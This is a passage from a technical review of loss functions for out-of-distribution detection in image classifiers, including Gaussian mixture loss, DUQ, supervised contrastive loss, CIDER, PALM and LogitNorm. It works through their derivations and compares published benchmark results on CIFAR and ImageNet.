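If every covariance is the identity matrix and the classes are equally common, the label term is distance-based cross-entropy with $\gamma = \tfrac12$, and the feature term is the centre loss, $\tfrac12\lVert h-\mu_y\rVert^2$, plus a constant. This simplest Gaussian mixture loss is the loss of Yang and colleagues with a particular scale. It also trains the features towards the Gaussian shape that the Mahalanobis score assumes.

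The general version learns a separate variance for each class and feature dimension. The cancellation then fails because $\lVert h\rVert^2$ no longer has the same coefficient in every logit. Suppose that, on the line, the class at 0 has a variance of 4 and the class at 4 has a variance of 1. An example of the narrow class has a label loss of about 0.04 at position 6 but 4.8 at position 10, where the wide class fits it better. The label loss now confines examples of the narrow class, but it still doesn't stop examples of the wide class from drifting far to the left.

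Wan and colleagues also add a margin by multiplying the squared distance to the correct class by $1+\alpha$ in the label term, so the quadratic terms no longer cancel even when the variances are equal. With centres at 0 and 4, the lowest label loss for the second class lies at $4(1+\alpha)/\alpha$ instead of at infinity. That is 8 for $\alpha=1$, their setting for MNIST, and about 17 for $\alpha=0.3$, their setting for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they used 0.01, which gives 404. A margin that small hardly confines the class, so the feature term has to keep the features near their centre.

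### Why feature likelihood alone collapses

Although the feature term alone holds the examples near their centres, training also needs the label term. Without it, a network can maximise feature likelihood by mapping every image to one point and placing all the class means there. Every distance is then zero, but all labels are equally probable and accuracy falls to chance. Learned variances make this worse, since shrinking them towards zero raises the density at that point without limit. The label term prevents the collapse because it can fall only if the classes separate.

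The label term is not always enough, as Wan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*, found when they changed the feature term. They replaced the likelihood under the correct class with the likelihood under the whole mixture of classes. Used directly, this term made the features either collapse to the origin or grow without limit, depending on its weight. They therefore replaced it with a lower bound, which amounts to penalising the average squared distance to all $K$ class means. With $\bar\mu$ for the average of those means, the penalty equals

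$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert h-\mu_k\rVert^2 = \lVert h-\bar\mu\rVert^2 + \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\mu_k-\bar\mu\rVert^2.$$

The right-hand side shows that this penalty pulls an example towards the middle of all the classes instead of its own centre. In the spare directions, this has the same effect as pulling it towards its own centre, because all class means have the same coordinates there. In the remaining directions, the penalty tends to pull the classes together.

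Their analysis shows how the balance depends on the weight. Assuming unit variance within each class, they derive an approximate loss whose minimum places all class means at the same distance $d$ from one another. This distance minimises

$$\log\left(1+(K-1)e^{-d^2/2}\right)+\lambda\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,d^2.$$

For ten classes and $\lambda=0.1$, the weight they used for image classification, the formula gives a spacing of about 2.7 standard deviations. At $\lambda=0.5$ and above, the minimum is at $d=0$ and the classes merge. They recommend a small $\lambda$, partly to keep the features from collapsing at the start of training.

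The Gaussian mixture loss improved classification accuracy. In the 2018 experiments, a ResNet-110 trained with it reached 95.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.7% for cross-entropy plus centre loss and 93.6% for cross-entropy alone. The 93.6% comes from the original ResNet paper, so some of the 1.4-point gap may reflect a different training recipe. On ImageNet, where both networks were otherwise trained the same way, the loss raised a ResNet-101's accuracy from 76.5% to 77.3%.

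Both papers tested detection on adversarial examples, which are images of known classes with small changes designed to cause mistakes. The 2018 paper scored altered MNIST digits by their distance to the predicted class mean. At the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal, the error rate was 3.1% with the Gaussian mixture loss and 10.2% with cross-entropy plus centre loss. It was 37.7% with plain cross-entropy, but Wan and colleagues used the largest logit as the score in that case, so both the loss and the score differ in this comparison. When they altered the digits in a way that also moved the features towards the target class mean, the error rate with the Gaussian mixture loss rose to 4.3%.

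In their 2020 experiments, Wan and colleagues compared losses using the same detection score, the estimated density of training features around each input. With a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting images altered by a simple one-step attack rose from 71.2% with cross-entropy to 99.3% with the Gaussian mixture loss. This is good evidence that the Gaussian mixture loss makes feature density more informative about altered images of known classes, but it does not show that the loss helps with new classes.

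### CASE: tight classes and spread-out centres

The losses so far separate the centres only through the label term. In *CASE*, Feng, Jin and Wang (2024) added a term that spreads them out directly, and tested the result on new classes. CASE scales the features $u$ and the learned class centres $v_c$ to length one. Its compactness loss is a cross-entropy with logits $-\lVert u-v_c\rVert^2/s$, where a small extra layer computes the scale $s$ for each input.

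The squared distance between two unit vectors is $2-2u^\top v_c$, so the constant again cancels, leaving the linear score $2u^\top v_c/s$. But an example on a sphere can't move off to infinity. If two centres are 90° apart, the loss is lowest when an example of the second class is 45° beyond its own centre, on the side away from the first. If all centres are equally spaced in a simplex frame, the pushes from the other classes balance and the best position is exactly on the centre. Spreading the centres therefore helps the compactness loss keep each class close to its centre.

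The separability loss averages an exponential of the squared distance between every pair of centres. The published formula has a positive exponent, so minimising it would draw the centres together. The text describes the opposite aim, which requires a minus sign:

$$L_{\text{sep}}=\frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{j\neq k} e^{-\lVert v_j-v_k\rVert^2}.$$

Feng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, and averaged detection results over nine OOD datasets. For CASE, they computed the OOD score by applying ODIN to the class distances.

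| Training data | Loss and detector | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | ID accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 47.2 | 86.8 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy, ODIN | 52.5 | 88.4 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CASE, ODIN | 20.2 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 60.4 | 81.6 | 69.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy, ODIN | 77.2 | 78.1 | 69.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CASE, ODIN | 47.3 | 88.7 | 74.6 |

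The cross-entropy networks in Feng and colleagues' comparison are weak. Genç and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with cross-entropy to 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.1% on CIFAR-100, even though theirs was the smaller network on CIFAR-100. The accuracy gain that Feng and colleagues report may therefore come mostly from the training recipe, and the detection gain may also be inflated.

Comparisons within CASE are more informative. On CIFAR-100, removing the separability loss raised FPR95 from 47.3% to 52.6% and lowered accuracy from 74.6% to 73.8%. Training on the separability loss alone gave 0.9% accuracy, about chance for 100 classes, because that loss uses only the class centres, not the images. So most of the benefit came from the cross-entropy on scaled distances, with a smaller contribution from spreading the centres.

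Feng and colleagues also credit CASE's learned centres, which gave better results than the fixed, evenly spaced centres of a similar loss. How much better is unclear, because two of their tables give different FPR95 values (52.5% and 59.7%) for the fixed-centre loss on CIFAR-100, although both use the ODIN score. An older loss, Generalized ODIN, did better than CASE on CIFAR-10, with an FPR95 of 17.1%, but much worse on CIFAR-100, with 71.5%. The main experiments pair CASE with softmax confidence, ODIN and a related logit score called energy. They do not show how replacing cross-entropy with CASE affects the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score.

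### Triplet loss

A network can also learn distances without any class centres. Triplet loss compares three training examples at a time: an anchor, a positive from the same class and a negative from another class. With feature vectors $h_a$, $h_p$ and $h_n$ and a margin $\alpha$, the loss is

$$L=\max\left(0,\ \lVert h_a-h_p\rVert^2-\lVert h_a-h_n\rVert^2+\alpha\right).$$

The triplet loss is zero when the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least $\alpha$. Otherwise, its gradient with respect to the positive is $2(h_p-h_a)$, which pulls the positive straight towards the anchor. This pull acts in every feature direction, including the spare ones that cross-entropy does not affect.

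The triplet loss stops pulling two examples of the same class together once the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least the margin $\alpha$. For example, with the anchor at 10, a positive at 6 and a negative at 0, the squared distances are 16 and 100, so the loss is zero for $\alpha=1$ and the two examples of the same class stay four units apart. A class can therefore remain wide as long as the other classes are far enough away. This is a weakness for distance-based detection, because OOD inputs can more easily fall within a wide class and go undetected.

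The choice of triplets, known as mining, matters because there are far too many to use them all. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, which give about 11 trillion triplets. After some training, most triplets satisfy the margin and contribute no gradient. Semi-hard mining picks negatives that are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but still within the margin. If the positive is at a squared distance of 16 and $\alpha=1$, it picks negatives at squared distances between 16 and 17.

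Genç and colleagues trained with random triplets on CIFAR-10 and semi-hard triplets on datasets with more classes. They classified each input by its nearest training example and used the distance to that example as the detection score. On CIFAR-100, this gave a near-OOD AUROC of 77.0% and an ID accuracy of 69.0%, compared with 80.9% and 77.1% for cross-entropy with a softmax score.

### DUQ: a separate distance test for each class

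The cancellation in distance-based cross-entropy happens because the softmax compares classes with one another. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, avoided it by testing each class separately. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), converts the distance to each class centroid $e_c$ into a value between 0 and 1:

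$$K_c=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $W_c$ is a learned matrix for class $c$, $n$ is the number of entries in the centroid, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. The predicted class has the largest $K_c$, and a low maximum marks the input as OOD. The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L=-\sum_c\left[q_c\log K_c+(1-q_c)\log(1-K_c)\right].$$

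For the correct class, $-\log K_y$ is the squared distance divided by $2n\sigma^2$, so DUQ's loss includes a centre loss. With centroids at 0 and 4 on the line, and $\sigma$ chosen so that $K_c$ is $e^{-0.1}$ at distance 1, the loss for an example of the second class is 0.23 at position 4, 0.43 at 6 and 3.6 at 10. Unlike distance-based cross-entropy, it is lowest for the example nearest its centroid.

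Networks of this type date from the 1990s but were hard to train. Van Amersfoort and colleagues stabilised training by computing each centroid as a slowly updated moving average of its class's transformed features, $W_c h$. They also needed weight decay, because without it the loss pushed the centroids farther apart with every batch.

### The two-sided gradient penalty

Tight class clusters do not help detection if the network maps OOD inputs into them. When a network maps different inputs to the same features, van Amersfoort and colleagues call it feature collapse. It happens because a classifier can ignore any variation in the input that does not affect the label.

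DUQ tries to prevent this by making the output respond to changes in the input. It adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\left\lVert\nabla_x\sum_c K_c\right\rVert^2-1\right)^2.$$

This two-sided penalty grows as the squared gradient norm moves away from one in either direction. A one-sided version, $\lambda\max(0,\lVert\cdot\rVert^2-1)$, limits only large gradients, so a network that gives the same output for every input would incur no penalty. In a small two-dimensional test, networks trained with no penalty or with the one-sided penalty stayed confident far from the training data, while the network trained with the two-sided penalty had high confidence only near the data.

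Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative. The penalty applies to the gradient of a single number, so at each image it requires the network to be sensitive in only one direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the network can remain insensitive to changes in the other 3,071 directions. The researchers also tried applying the penalty to the feature vector, which should be more thorough, but this relied on noisy gradient estimates and gave unsatisfactory results on larger datasets.

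The penalty probably also affects the clusters more directly, by discouraging examples from gathering at one point. $K_c$ is flat at its peak, so an example exactly on its centroid and far from the other centroids has a gradient near zero and incurs almost the full penalty. This is consistent with what van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect, that on varied data DUQ without the penalty maps too many different images onto the centroids.

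The DUQ experiments used a small convolutional network trained on FashionMNIST (clothing images), with MNIST digits as the OOD data, and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data. DUQ scored each input by its largest $K_c$ across the classes.

| ID and OOD data | Training | AUROC (%) | ID accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | Cross-entropy with a softmax score | 84.3 | 92.4 |
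| FashionMNIST, MNIST | DUQ without penalty | 94.8 | 92.4 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | DUQ with λ = 0.05 | 95.5 | 92.4 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | DUQ with λ = 0.5 | 93.2 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Cross-entropy with a softmax score | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | DUQ without penalty | 86.1 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | DUQ with λ = 0.5 | 92.7 | 93.2 |

On FashionMNIST, the distance-based loss accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and a strong penalty slightly reduced it. On CIFAR-10, the distance-based loss without the penalty did worse than cross-entropy, so compactness alone did not help. Adding the penalty raised AUROC by 6.6 points and lowered accuracy by one point. A clear explanation for the lower accuracy is that the penalty makes the network respond to input changes that may be irrelevant to the label. As in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the cross-entropy baseline used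 its softmax output, so the table does not isolate the effect of the loss on a fixed distance score.

The gradient penalty also slowed training, raising the time per epoch on CIFAR-10 from 27 to 103 seconds. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that attempts to train DUQ with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet did not produce a model of reasonable quality. The paper attributes this to the gradient penalty and replaces it with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. DUQ then trained successfully with carefully chosen settings, but its detection result on SVHN still varied by 6.3 points between runs, compared with 1.6 for DDU, a method that trains an ordinary softmax classifier and then fits a Gaussian to each class's features. DDU's average result was also slightly better.

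The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* groups DUQ and DDU as methods that need only one pass through one network. It cites a 2022 study by Postels and colleagues, who found that the reliability of such methods depends on architecture and training choices.

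## Contrastive and prototype losses on the unit sphere

CASE places features on the unit sphere and gathers each class around a learned centre. Supervised contrastive loss also works on the sphere, but it compares the images in a batch directly with one another, much as triplet loss does, so it needs no centres.

### Supervised contrastive loss

Training starts by making two randomly altered copies of each image in a batch. The network computes the features $h$ of every copy. A small extra network $g$, called the projection head, maps them to a shorter vector, which training then scales to length one:

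$$r = \frac{g(h)}{\lVert g(h)\rVert}.$$

The positives of a copy are all the other copies with the same label. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, write the loss for copy $i$ as

$$L_i = -\log\frac{\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} e^{r_i^\top r_p/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{r_i^\top r_k/\tau}},$$

where $P(i)$ is the set of positives and the lower sum runs over every other copy in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the most similar pairs dominate the sums. A version without labels has only one positive for each copy, the other copy of the same image.

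Suppose a copy has two positives with cosines of 0.9 and 0.5, one negative with a cosine of 0, and $\tau=0.1$. Dividing the cosines by $\tau$ and exponentiating gives about 8,103, 148 and 1. The loss is then within 0.0002 of its lowest possible value, $\log 2$, although one positive is still 60° away. About 98% of the remaining pull acts on the positive that is already close. If the loss averages the logarithms over the positives, instead of taking the logarithm of the average, it pulls the distant positive in and pushes the close one out until both are equally similar to the copy.

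The number of positives depends on the batch. A batch of 512 images gives 1,024 copies, and each copy has about 101 positives on CIFAR-10 but only about 9 on CIFAR-100.

### SSD+ and KNN+

SSD+ combines this loss with the Mahalanobis score. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 500 epochs, then discarded the projection head and scaled the features $h$ to length one. They computed a single mean and covariance for the whole training set because this worked better than using the class labels.

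A small example shows what Mahalanobis distance from a single mean can detect. If three perfectly tight classes lie 120° apart on the unit circle, their mean is the centre and their variance is ½ in every direction of the plane. Every point on the circle therefore has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2, whether it lies on a class or halfway between two. Only an input whose features leave the plane gets a high score, because the training data hardly vary in directions outside it. The same holds for ten equally spaced classes in nine dimensions.

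Real features are less regular, but one measurement supports the same conclusion. Sehwag and colleagues examined CIFAR-10 features one principal direction at a time and found that the directions with the largest variance were the least useful for separating CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images.

The contrastive loss helped most on a difficult pair, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. With the Mahalanobis score, AUROC was about 55% for a cross-entropy network and 72.1% for a supervised contrastive one. Both networks trained for the same number of epochs, so training length doesn't explain the gap. Contrastive training without labels reached 69.6%, so most of the improvement came from comparing images. A network must keep details that a classifier can discard to tell all the images apart, and some of those details also distinguish new classes.

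Even so, the distance score trailed the simplest baseline, ordinary softmax confidence, which reached 78.0% on this pair. The SSD+ results table lists 78.3%, but that figure comes from the softmax output of a small classifier trained on the contrastive features.

KNN+ applies the nearest-neighbour score to a network trained with supervised contrastive loss. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Liu and Qin, replacing cross-entropy with this loss raised the average AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score from 94.2% to 97.9%. The average AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose from 87.0% to 97.0%, and its FPR95 on Places365 fell from 85.9% to 26.1%. Part of the Mahalanobis improvement may come from a change in the score itself, because SSD+, the contrastive version, also computes the mean and covariance differently.

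### CIDER: the compactness loss

In *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue that supervised contrastive loss leaves the classes too close together for good detection. Their method, CIDER, uses one loss term to gather each class around a prototype and another to spread the prototypes apart.

The network is the same as before, with a two-layer projection head that outputs 128 numbers. Both loss terms are computed from the unit vector $r$ after the head. The detector uses the features $h$ from before the head, so training shapes them only indirectly.

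CIDER models each class with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which gives a unit vector $r$ the density

$$p(r\mid c) = Z_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, m_c^\top r}.$$

Here $m_c$ is the unit-length prototype of class $c$, and $\kappa$ sets how tightly the class's features concentrate around it. At $\kappa=0$ the features are uniformly distributed over the sphere. The factor $Z_d(\kappa)$ makes the density integrate to one. This distribution is the spherical counterpart of a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions, because restricting $e^{-\kappa\lVert r-m_c\rVert^2/2}$ to unit vectors gives $e^{\kappa m_c^\top r}$ times a constant.

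If all classes are equally common and share the same $\kappa$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label. The factor $Z_d(\kappa)$ cancels, and with $\tau = 1/\kappa$ the result is

$$p(c\mid r) = \frac{e^{m_c^\top r/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{m_j^\top r/\tau}}.$$

The compactness loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct labels:

$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{m_{y_i}^\top r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{m_j^\top r_i/\tau}}.$$

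This loss is cross-entropy with unit-length prototypes as the weight vectors and no biases. It has no term for the density of the features, so training does not fit the full von Mises–Fisher model. The model motivates the loss but does not describe the trained network, whose features cluster much more tightly around their prototypes than the model predicts. Ming and colleagues set $\tau=0.1$, which means $\kappa=10$. In 128 dimensions, a distribution with this $\kappa$ places a typical example about 86° from its prototype. On CIFAR-10, the trained examples lay about 21° from theirs, which corresponds to a $\kappa$ of roughly 900.

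The compactness loss has a practical advantage over supervised contrastive loss because it depends less on how many positives a batch contains. It compares each copy with the class prototypes instead of with other copies. CIDER had better detection results than supervised contrastive loss at every batch size Ming and colleagues tried.

### CIDER: the dispersion loss and moving prototypes

The second term penalises prototypes that point in similar directions:

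$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq i} e^{m_i^\top m_j/\tau}\right).$$

The exponential gives the closest pairs the most weight. At $\tau=0.1$, a prototype with cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 to two others has an average exponential of about 74, compared with 1 if both cosines are 0. The mean cosine is 0 in both cases.

The full loss is $L_{\text{dis}}+\lambda_c L_{\text{comp}}$, with $\lambda_c=2$ by default. Ming and colleagues trained for 500 epochs with batches of 512 images.

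The prototypes are moving averages of the embeddings, not parameters that gradient descent adjusts. After each copy of class $c$, training applies the update

$$m_c \leftarrow \frac{\alpha\, m_c + (1-\alpha)\, r}{\lVert \alpha\, m_c + (1-\alpha)\, r\rVert}.$$

Each prototype includes recent embeddings, so the gradient of the dispersion loss can reach the network through them. Ming and colleagues used $\alpha=0.95$ for CIFAR-10 and $\alpha=0.5$ for CIFAR-100. A batch contains about 102 copies of each CIFAR-10 class, or about 10 of each CIFAR-100 class. In both cases, that many updates reduce the old prototype's weight to less than 1%, so the dispersion loss in effect separates the classes as they appear in the current batch.

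Over three CIFAR-10 runs, updating the prototypes with moving averages instead of learning them by gradient descent lowered average FPR95 by 5.1 points, and the results varied less between runs.

### How far apart ten classes can be

Ten equally spaced prototypes can be at most $\arccos(-1/9)\approx 96.4°$ apart, which is the angle in the simplex frame of neural collapse. If the spacing is uneven, their mean cosine still cannot fall below $-1/9$. This limit applies directly to the figures from Ming and colleagues, who measured the mean cosine on the CIFAR-10 test set and converted it to an angle.

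The last two columns of the table give the values of CIDER's two loss terms at each spacing, for ten equally spaced prototypes, $\tau=0.1$ and an example exactly on its own prototype.

| Training loss | Mean angle between prototypes | Mean angle from example to own prototype | Compactness loss | Dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.17° | 24.53° | 0.020 | 3.9 |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.50° | 22.08° | 0.005 | 2.5 |
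| CIDER | 87.53° | 21.35° | 0.0006 | 0.4 |
| Limit for ten classes | 96.4° | – | 0.0001 | −1.1 |

The angular spacing between classes fell 20.9° short of the limit with supervised contrastive loss and 8.9° short with CIDER. CIDER closed about 70% of the gap between the cross-entropy spacing and the limit. Its classes were hardly tighter than those from supervised contrastive loss, so the main change was in the spacing.

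A separate dispersion term has an effect because, once the classes are moderately far apart, the compactness loss barely falls as they separate further. In the calculated losses, widening the angle between classes from 75.5° to 87.5° lowers the compactness loss by only 0.004 but lowers the dispersion loss by 2.1.

The cross-entropy figure may not be fully comparable with the others, because angles between uncentred ResNet class means cannot exceed 90°, a limit that does not apply to the output of a projection head. A mean angle also does not show whether classes have merged. If five prototypes sat at one point and five at the opposite point, the mean cosine would be exactly $-1/9$, even though there would be only two distinct groups.

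Ming and colleagues also measured how much farther OOD inputs lie from their nearest prototype than ID inputs do. Averaged over five OOD datasets, the difference was 12.0° with cross-entropy, 29.9° with supervised contrastive loss and 42.5° with CIDER. They explain the gain by supposing that OOD inputs lie between the ID classes, as a fox might fall between cat and dog. But with CIDER the average OOD input was about 64° from its nearest prototype. A point midway between two prototypes 87.5° apart would be only about 44° from each, so the typical OOD input is far from every class, not directly between two.

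This much larger gap barely changed detection on CIFAR-10. Average AUROC was 97.3% for CIDER, 97.2% for KNN+ and 97.4% for SSD+. AUROC depends on how much the ID and OOD scores overlap, and moving already easy-to-detect inputs farther away increases the average gap without reducing the overlap.

### The CIFAR-100 results and ablation

CIDER detected OOD inputs better than supervised contrastive learning when Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. They used the same 500-epoch schedule and the same scores for both methods, so the loss is the main difference. CIDER reduced average FPR95 over five OOD datasets from 60.2% to 46.9% with the nearest-neighbour score, and from 67.2% to 44.4% with the Mahalanobis score. The AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score improved less, from 86.1% to 87.7%.

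The 46.9% is probably somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of several values of $\alpha$ that Ming and colleagues compared on the same five OOD datasets. The OpenOOD protocol forbids this kind of tuning.

They also trained with each loss term on its own. The table gives AUROC for the nearest-neighbour score, in percent.

| Test | Compactness alone | Compactness and dispersion | Change |
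|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 85.75 | 96.33 | +10.58 |
| SVHN | 91.33 | 95.16 | +3.83 |
| Textures | 87.21 | 90.42 | +3.21 |
| iSUN | 84.45 | 82.98 | −1.47 |
| Places365 | 79.63 | 73.43 | −6.20 |
| Mean AUROC | 85.67 | 87.67 | +2.00 |
| ID accuracy | 75.19 | 75.35 | +0.16 |

With dispersion alone, accuracy was 2.03% and mean AUROC 54.1%, both close to chance, much as with CASE's separability loss on its own.

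The table supports a weaker claim than Ming and colleagues' conclusion that dispersion is the key to detection. Adding dispersion lowered AUROC on two of the five datasets, and the gain in the mean comes entirely from LSUN. Over the other four datasets, the mean is 85.7% without dispersion and 85.5% with it. In three CIFAR-100 runs of the full method, AUROC had a standard deviation of 1.0 points on average and 3.9 points on Places365, so single runs aren't enough to determine the size of either the gain or the loss.

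CIFAR-100 has classes such as forest, mountain and sea. If a Places365 scene resembles one of these classes closely enough to be embedded at that class's prototype, moving the other prototypes away does not help detect it. This would explain why dispersion did not help on Places365, but not why the result got worse.

### Accuracy from a classifier trained afterwards

CIDER trains no classification layer, so Ming and colleagues measured accuracy by training a linear classifier on the unit-length features $h$ after the main training. The 75.35% above is this classifier's accuracy. Dispersion hardly affected the accuracy, which fits the small change in compactness loss, because accuracy and compactness loss both measure how well the known classes separate from one another.

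The cross-entropy network in the same comparison reached 74.59%, but it trained for only 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10, CIDER reached 94.58% accuracy after 500 epochs, and cross-entropy reached 94.21% after 100. These small advantages may come from longer training. Genç and colleagues reached 77.1% on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy and a smaller ResNet-18.

Training with CIDER takes longer than training with cross-entropy because the schedule has more epochs and each epoch is slower. In *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024) timed a ResNet-34 on one graphics card at 12.3 seconds per epoch with cross-entropy and 23.7 with CIDER. At those speeds, 200 epochs of cross-entropy take about 41 minutes and 500 epochs of CIDER take about 3.3 hours.

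### PALM: several prototypes per class

CIDER assumes that the embeddings of each class gather around a single direction. Lu and colleagues drop this assumption in PALM, which gives each class six prototypes and models it as a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions.

Suppose a class contains two kinds of image whose embeddings lie 90° apart. A single prototype sits halfway between them, 45° from each. The compactness loss pulls both kinds towards this empty region, and an OOD input embedded at the prototype matches the class perfectly. If each kind had its own prototype, the same input would be 45° from both.

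PALM's main loss replaces the single exponential for each class with a weighted sum over its prototypes:

$$L_{\text{MLE}} = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{k} w_{i,k}^{y_i}\, e^{r_i^\top m_k^{y_i}/\tau}}{\sum_c\sum_{k} w_{i,k}^{c}\, e^{r_i^\top m_k^{c}/\tau}}.$$

The weight $w_{i,k}^{c}$ says how strongly copy $i$ belongs to prototype $k$ of class $c$. Training computes these weights anew for each batch, in two steps:

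1. It takes the exponentials of the cosines between a class's copies and its prototypes, and rescales them until every prototype receives an equal share of the copies. This stops one prototype from absorbing the whole class.
2. For each copy, it keeps the five largest of the six weights and sets the smallest to zero.

The prototypes then move towards their assigned copies, with $\alpha=0.999$. A second loss term draws prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Adding this term lowered average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 33.8% to 28.0%.

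In that CIFAR-100 comparison, which used the same five OOD datasets as Ming and colleagues, CIDER's FPR95 was 40.9%, about 13 points higher than PALM's. The methods differed in both training loss and score, since PALM used the Mahalanobis score and CIDER the nearest-neighbour score. When both used the nearest-neighbour score, PALM's FPR95 was 30.2%, still more than 10 points lower than CIDER's. Over three runs, PALM's FPR95 averaged 31.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points.

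However, PALM is sensitive to its temperature. Its FPR95 was 28.0% at $\tau=0.1$, but 49.7% at 0.05 and 52.9% at 0.2. Halving or doubling the temperature therefore raised FPR95 by more than PALM had lowered it relative to CIDER. The additional prototypes also brought no clear benefit on CIFAR-10, where PALM had a worse average FPR95 than CIDER (15.0% versus 13.0%) but a slightly better AUROC (97.6% versus 97.3%).

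### CIDER and PALM in later tests

Most of these OOD datasets look quite different from CIFAR images. Lu and colleagues also tested PALM on the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives their AUROC figures in percent.

| ID data | OOD group | Cross-entropy, softmax | Cross-entropy, nearest neighbour | CIDER | PALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 98.1 |
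| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 | 80.2 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8 | 82.4 | 80.5 | 93.0 |

Lu and colleagues describe PALM as superior on both CIFAR datasets, but its large gain was on far-OOD data. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD data, where the unfamiliar objects resemble the known classes, both prototype methods did worse than plain cross-entropy with either score.

Their separate near-OOD experiment shows the same weakness. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, AUROC was 76.3% for softmax confidence, 75.9% for KNN+, 73.3% for CIDER and 72.3% for PALM. PALM still had the best average over four near-OOD datasets, at 81.8%, helped by 95.0% on one set of resized ImageNet images. It reached 82.5% on another ImageNet set that was resized differently, so part of the 95.0% probably comes from detecting resizing artefacts rather than new classes.

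Feature collapse is a likely reason for the near-OOD results, since training the network to map varied images of a class to a small region of feature space teaches it to ignore the differences among them. With 100 classes instead of ten, there are many more such regions where an unfamiliar object's features can fall.

*GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026), a single-author preprint, retrained CIDER three times with the OpenOOD code and obtained more favourable results than earlier reruns. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD data, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 91.7% and an FPR95 of 27.2% with CIDER, compared with 90.6% and 34.0% with cross-entropy. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of only 78.4% with CIDER, compared with 88.0% with cross-entropy, so anyone who trains with CIDER has to use a distance score.

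On CIFAR-100 near-OOD data, Abrahao reports 79.2% for CIDER after 100 epochs of training. It is unclear whether this beats cross-entropy trained for the same number of epochs, because one table in the preprint lists cross-entropy at 77.8% and another at 80.3%, which is closer to the 80.2% that Lu and colleagues list. Cross-entropy reached 81.3% after 400 epochs, but CIDER was trained for only 100, far fewer than the original 500. The 6-point difference between the two CIDER figures, 73.1% and 79.2%, suggests that its near-OOD performance depends heavily on the training set-up.

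PALM's benchmark figures come only from Lu and colleagues, because Abrahao did not rerun it. Abrahao's method keeps the ordinary classifier and adds loss terms that control feature length. With the nearest-neighbour score, it reached 89.0% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD data, below both CIDER and cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 it reached 81.4%, about the same as cross-entropy trained for the same 400 epochs.

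## Losses that control the length of logits and features

CIDER and PALM fix the length of the vectors they train on by placing them on a unit sphere, but they also drop the ordinary classifier. LogitNorm, the loss that Wei and colleagues proposed, keeps the classifier and changes a single step. During training, it divides the logit vector by its own length before applying the softmax:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}.$$

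The temperature $\tau$ is a fixed positive number, so the logit vector passed to the softmax has length $1/\tau$ for every example. Under ordinary cross-entropy, a network can lower its loss on a correctly classified example just by lengthening the logits. Here, lengthening them doesn't change the loss, because multiplying $z$ by a positive factor multiplies $\lVert z\rVert$ by the same factor, and the two cancel. For example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class correct and $\tau=1$, the loss is 0.72 both before and after doubling the logits.

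The gradient shows the same thing. Write $\hat z = z/\lVert z\rVert$, and let $p$ be the softmax of $\hat z/\tau$ and $q$ the label. Then

$$\nabla_z L = \frac{1}{\tau\lVert z\rVert}\left(I-\hat z\hat z^\top\right)(p-q).$$

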